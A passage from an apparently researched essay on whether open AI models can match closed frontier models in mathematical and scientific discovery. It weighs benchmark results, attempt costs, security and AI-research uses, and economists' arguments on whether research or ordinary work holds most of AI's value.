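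Some discoveries came from models that anyone could pay to use. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than fifty years old, and timed the announcement to coincide with the model's full public release (Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them.

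### A discovery with an almost open model

The best candidate for a comparable result from an open developer is a proof about chaotic systems. In 1995 the French mathematician Étienne Ghys conjectured that every system of a certain chaotic kind is equivalent to a standard algebraic system. *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2026) proves this in complex dimension three and for some systems in higher dimensions. Zhang produced the proof with help from Intern-S2, a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A team at Peking University checked the proof in Lean.

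Intern-S2 began exploring the problem in August and produced thousands of pages of derivations with guidance from Zhang and the mathematician Xu Disheng, who corrected it and chose which ideas to pursue, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026). 赵 (2026) reports in *国内学者使用国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题* that another mathematician had tried the problem with the closed GPT-6 and failed to find a proof. That is weak evidence that Intern-S2 is the better model, since the other attempt may have involved much less guidance.

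Zhang used an internal version of Intern-S2, so the discovery was not strictly made with an open model. The laboratory has published a preview version with 35 billion parameters, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models (*Intern-S2-Preview*). It could run on one graphics card, but nobody has shown that it could have helped Zhang as much as the internal version did.

Open models have probably already passed some of the closed models that made discoveries earlier in the year. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than any closed model on sale before September, including Sol. Kimi might therefore have been able to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, but no one can test this fairly now that the proof is public.

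A lag matters more in research than in checking invoices, because somebody else may solve an open problem in the four months that an invoice can wait. OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The two had actually solved closely related problems, and they announced their solutions 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result.

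For everyone except the competitors, the harm from waiting depends on the discovery's practical use. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations treat them as perfectly smooth. But if a drug could save 30,000 lives a year, a four-month delay would lead to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

### Set questions and open problems

Open models come much closer to closed ones on science tests than these discoveries would suggest. In CAISI's July assessment, for example, the open GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the science test GPQA Diamond and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 93%. On this year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The run cost 12 cents, about 140 times less than one with Claude Fable 5, according to Cline's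 *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. (Cline makes a coding agent and did its own testing.)

Someone who sets an olympiad problem knows that it has a solution a gifted student can find in an hour or two with known methods. With an open problem, nobody knows whether the statement is true, so a model may spend days trying to prove something false. One of the leading researchers on Navier–Stokes told Quanta that ten years ago nobody believed the equations could blow up.

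Training a model for open problems is also harder. Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and old competitions supply thousands of them. But a model that fails every attempt at a famous conjecture has no successes to learn from.

Models may give up because they recognise a problem as unsolved. OpenAI told Sol not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study that tests models on randomly chosen conjectures, tells them not to assume a problem is unsolvable just because it is labelled open. In a second attempt, the model must treat its first as "untrusted research notes" and check each claim before relying on it.

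In November, researchers from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University tested models on theoretical computer science with TCSExam. Its 100 questions include 20 theorems from recent papers, which the models had to prove from scratch, and conjectures that are still open. 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026) reports that some models found new constructions, but none solved an open conjecture on its own. This suggests that a model can be good at proving known theorems and still fail at open conjectures. The test can't show that such conjectures are beyond AI, because OpenAI had published a disproof of a major conjecture in the same field nine days earlier.

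### When a cheaper model or a special tool is enough

Kimi produced one of the new constructions in TCSExam. The task was to draw as many lines as possible between 124 points without forming a triangle or a quadrilateral. Kimi drew 630, one more than the previous record, according to *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」* (郑, 2026). A short program can check such a drawing quickly, so a researcher can let a cheap model try thousands of times and keep the best result.

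Whether repeated attempts with a cheap model work for proofs depends on how often it succeeds. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If each attempt cost $500, each solved problem cost about $5,400. An open model at $50 per attempt would cost $5,000 per solved problem if it succeeded 1% of the time, but $50,000 if it succeeded 0.1% of the time. Its chance of solving a very hard problem may be practically zero, and repeated attempts help less than this calculation implies because a model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again.

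Specialised training can also make up for a weaker general model. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model from late 2025, uses a second model to check its proofs and a third to check the criticisms. It scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. On a harder set of proofs it scored 61.9%, compared with 65.7% for Google's Gemini Deep Think (The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It isn't a general language model, and biologists can download it.

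Sometimes the decisive idea comes from people. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had made related equations blow up by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. Their construction needed an outside force that was too irregular for the prize, and the agents found a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

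Breakthroughs therefore don't always need the strongest model. But the most important proofs of the autumn came from models stronger than any on sale, and no downloadable model has produced a result as important as those on Navier–Stokes or local smoothing.

### Other work that needs the best model

Programming is the clearest counterexample to premise 5. Interconnects called coding agents the first area where a huge market would keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence, and Anthropic's revenue since the release of Claude Code supports that. Most of these customers are building ordinary software, not doing science. Nathan Lambert expects the closed labs to delay releasing their best models to customers who pay by the token, partly to save computing capacity for higher-margin products.

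Open models may soon be good enough for many of the programming tasks that people now give to closed ones. But even Claude Fable 5.2 fails about half the tasks in FrontierCode, so a lot of harder programming remains.

Security needs strong models for a different reason. Suppose a company's software has 50 hidden flaws, of which the best open model can find 20 and the best closed model 30. If the company uses the open model and fixes 20, attackers can find ten more once an open model matches today's closed one. Using the closed model now and fixing all 30 prevents this. Attackers can use closed models too, but their developers can block them. Open models trail closed ones by several months in cyber ability, which gives defenders time to act if they use the stronger model during those months.

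Some companies already spend large sums on such searches. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography with Mythos Preview. The search was partly science, but its practical purpose was to find the weaknesses before somebody else did.

In AI research, the model costs little compared with the experiments it plans. Suppose an experiment uses $100,000 of computing time, and planning it costs $100 with an open model or $1,000 with a closed one. If the closed model raises the chance of a useful result from 50% to 55%, it saves an average of $5,000 in wasted computing for an extra $900. The same reasoning applies to chip design, where a mistake can ruin an expensive production run. But leading AI developers use their own models for AI research, so that research strengthens their lead without bringing in revenue from customers.

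Firms may also need the best model simply because their rivals have it, as in lawsuits and share trading. All this work could easily add up to more than scientific research. Premise 5 is therefore false if "the tasks left over" means the work for which people will pay frontier prices. The weaker claim that most tasks people give to AI won't need the strongest model is much more plausible.

### A discovery has to be made only once

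A theorem has to be proved only once, and people with weak models, or none, can then use the result, whereas a company that needs 1,000 invoices checked this month will need another 1,000 checked next month. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long any computer must take to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, so this one disproof tells many researchers that some problems may be easier than they thought.

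A small share of model use can produce a large share of the value. Suppose businesses spend $1 billion a year on AI for routine work that is worth $2 billion to them. A laboratory spends another $5 million on a frontier model and discovers a cheaper way to make fertiliser, which saves farmers $1 billion a year. The laboratory accounts for about 0.5% of the spending on AI but a third of the first year's value. The farmers' savings continue the next year without further use of the model, while the businesses have to pay again for AI to do their routine work.

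Spending on mathematics has also been small so far. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost OpenAI between $400,000 and $4 million. By comparison, customers of OpenRouter, a small part of the market, were spending up to $35 million a week in November. If only breakthroughs needed the strongest models, the developers of those models would have a very small market for tokens, however valuable the breakthroughs were.

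### Whether research or ordinary work is worth more

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that even the value of AI to society will come mostly from ordinary work. Their starting point is what made American workers more productive between 1988 and 2022:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
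|---|---|
| Research by private firms | 0.2 |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 |
| Other gains in efficiency, such as better management | 0.4 |
| Mostly more equipment and buildings per worker | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research and development thus accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of 1% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff. An AI that could replace both would therefore create most of its value outside research.

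They add that firms keep only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors and customers gain from it too. So a firm deciding where to use AI has less reason to choose research than the value of that research to society would suggest. They conclude that AI companies would earn more from ordinary office work than from models that reason like a Nobel laureate.

Their last argument is that research jobs are hard to automate. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists, such as preparing tissue samples and applying for grants, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. They argue that by the time AI can do all 14, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

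Mathematics has not followed that order. AI was proving major theorems in 2026, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete only about one freelance project in six. But mathematics is unusually easy research to automate, because it needs no laboratory and computers can check the proofs. The 2026 results are therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could run a drug trial.

Several heads of AI companies hold the opposite view. OpenAI's Sam Altman has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to help cure all diseases. The economic case for their view is that better technology keeps adding to growth. Suppose two economies are the same size and both grow 2% a year. Automating ordinary work then raises output in the first by 50% once, without changing its later growth rate, while faster research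 raises growth in the second to 3% for good. The second economy is poorer at first but overtakes the other after about 42 years.

Erdil and Barnett would reject the assumption that growth returns to 2%. They expect automation to speed up growth even without more formal research, because firms would invest the extra output in more machines and AI and learn from using them. They concede that past data may understate what research contributes. But they calculate that even if research caused all the gains in efficiency, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour would.

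AI research could be an exception, because better AI can do more AI research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the standard expectation as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so progress would soon slow without more chips. Anthropic's recent acceleration seems to have come partly from AI's help with research and partly from added computing power, so it fits both views so far.

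The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy that gradually automates both ordinary production and research. Growth accelerates, but the acceleration raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The tasks still done by people limit growth, much as a new drug has to go through trials however quickly AI designed it. Jones and Tonetti based their model on past automation, so it may underestimate how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks.

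The long-run question is open, but it hardly affects what buyers will pay for in the next few years. If Erdil and Barnett are right, closed developers will earn most of their money from ordinary work that open models can't yet do. If research turns out to be worth more, closed developers can't collect much of that value by selling tokens. They would have to own some of the discoveries, which patents allow for new drugs but not for theorems.
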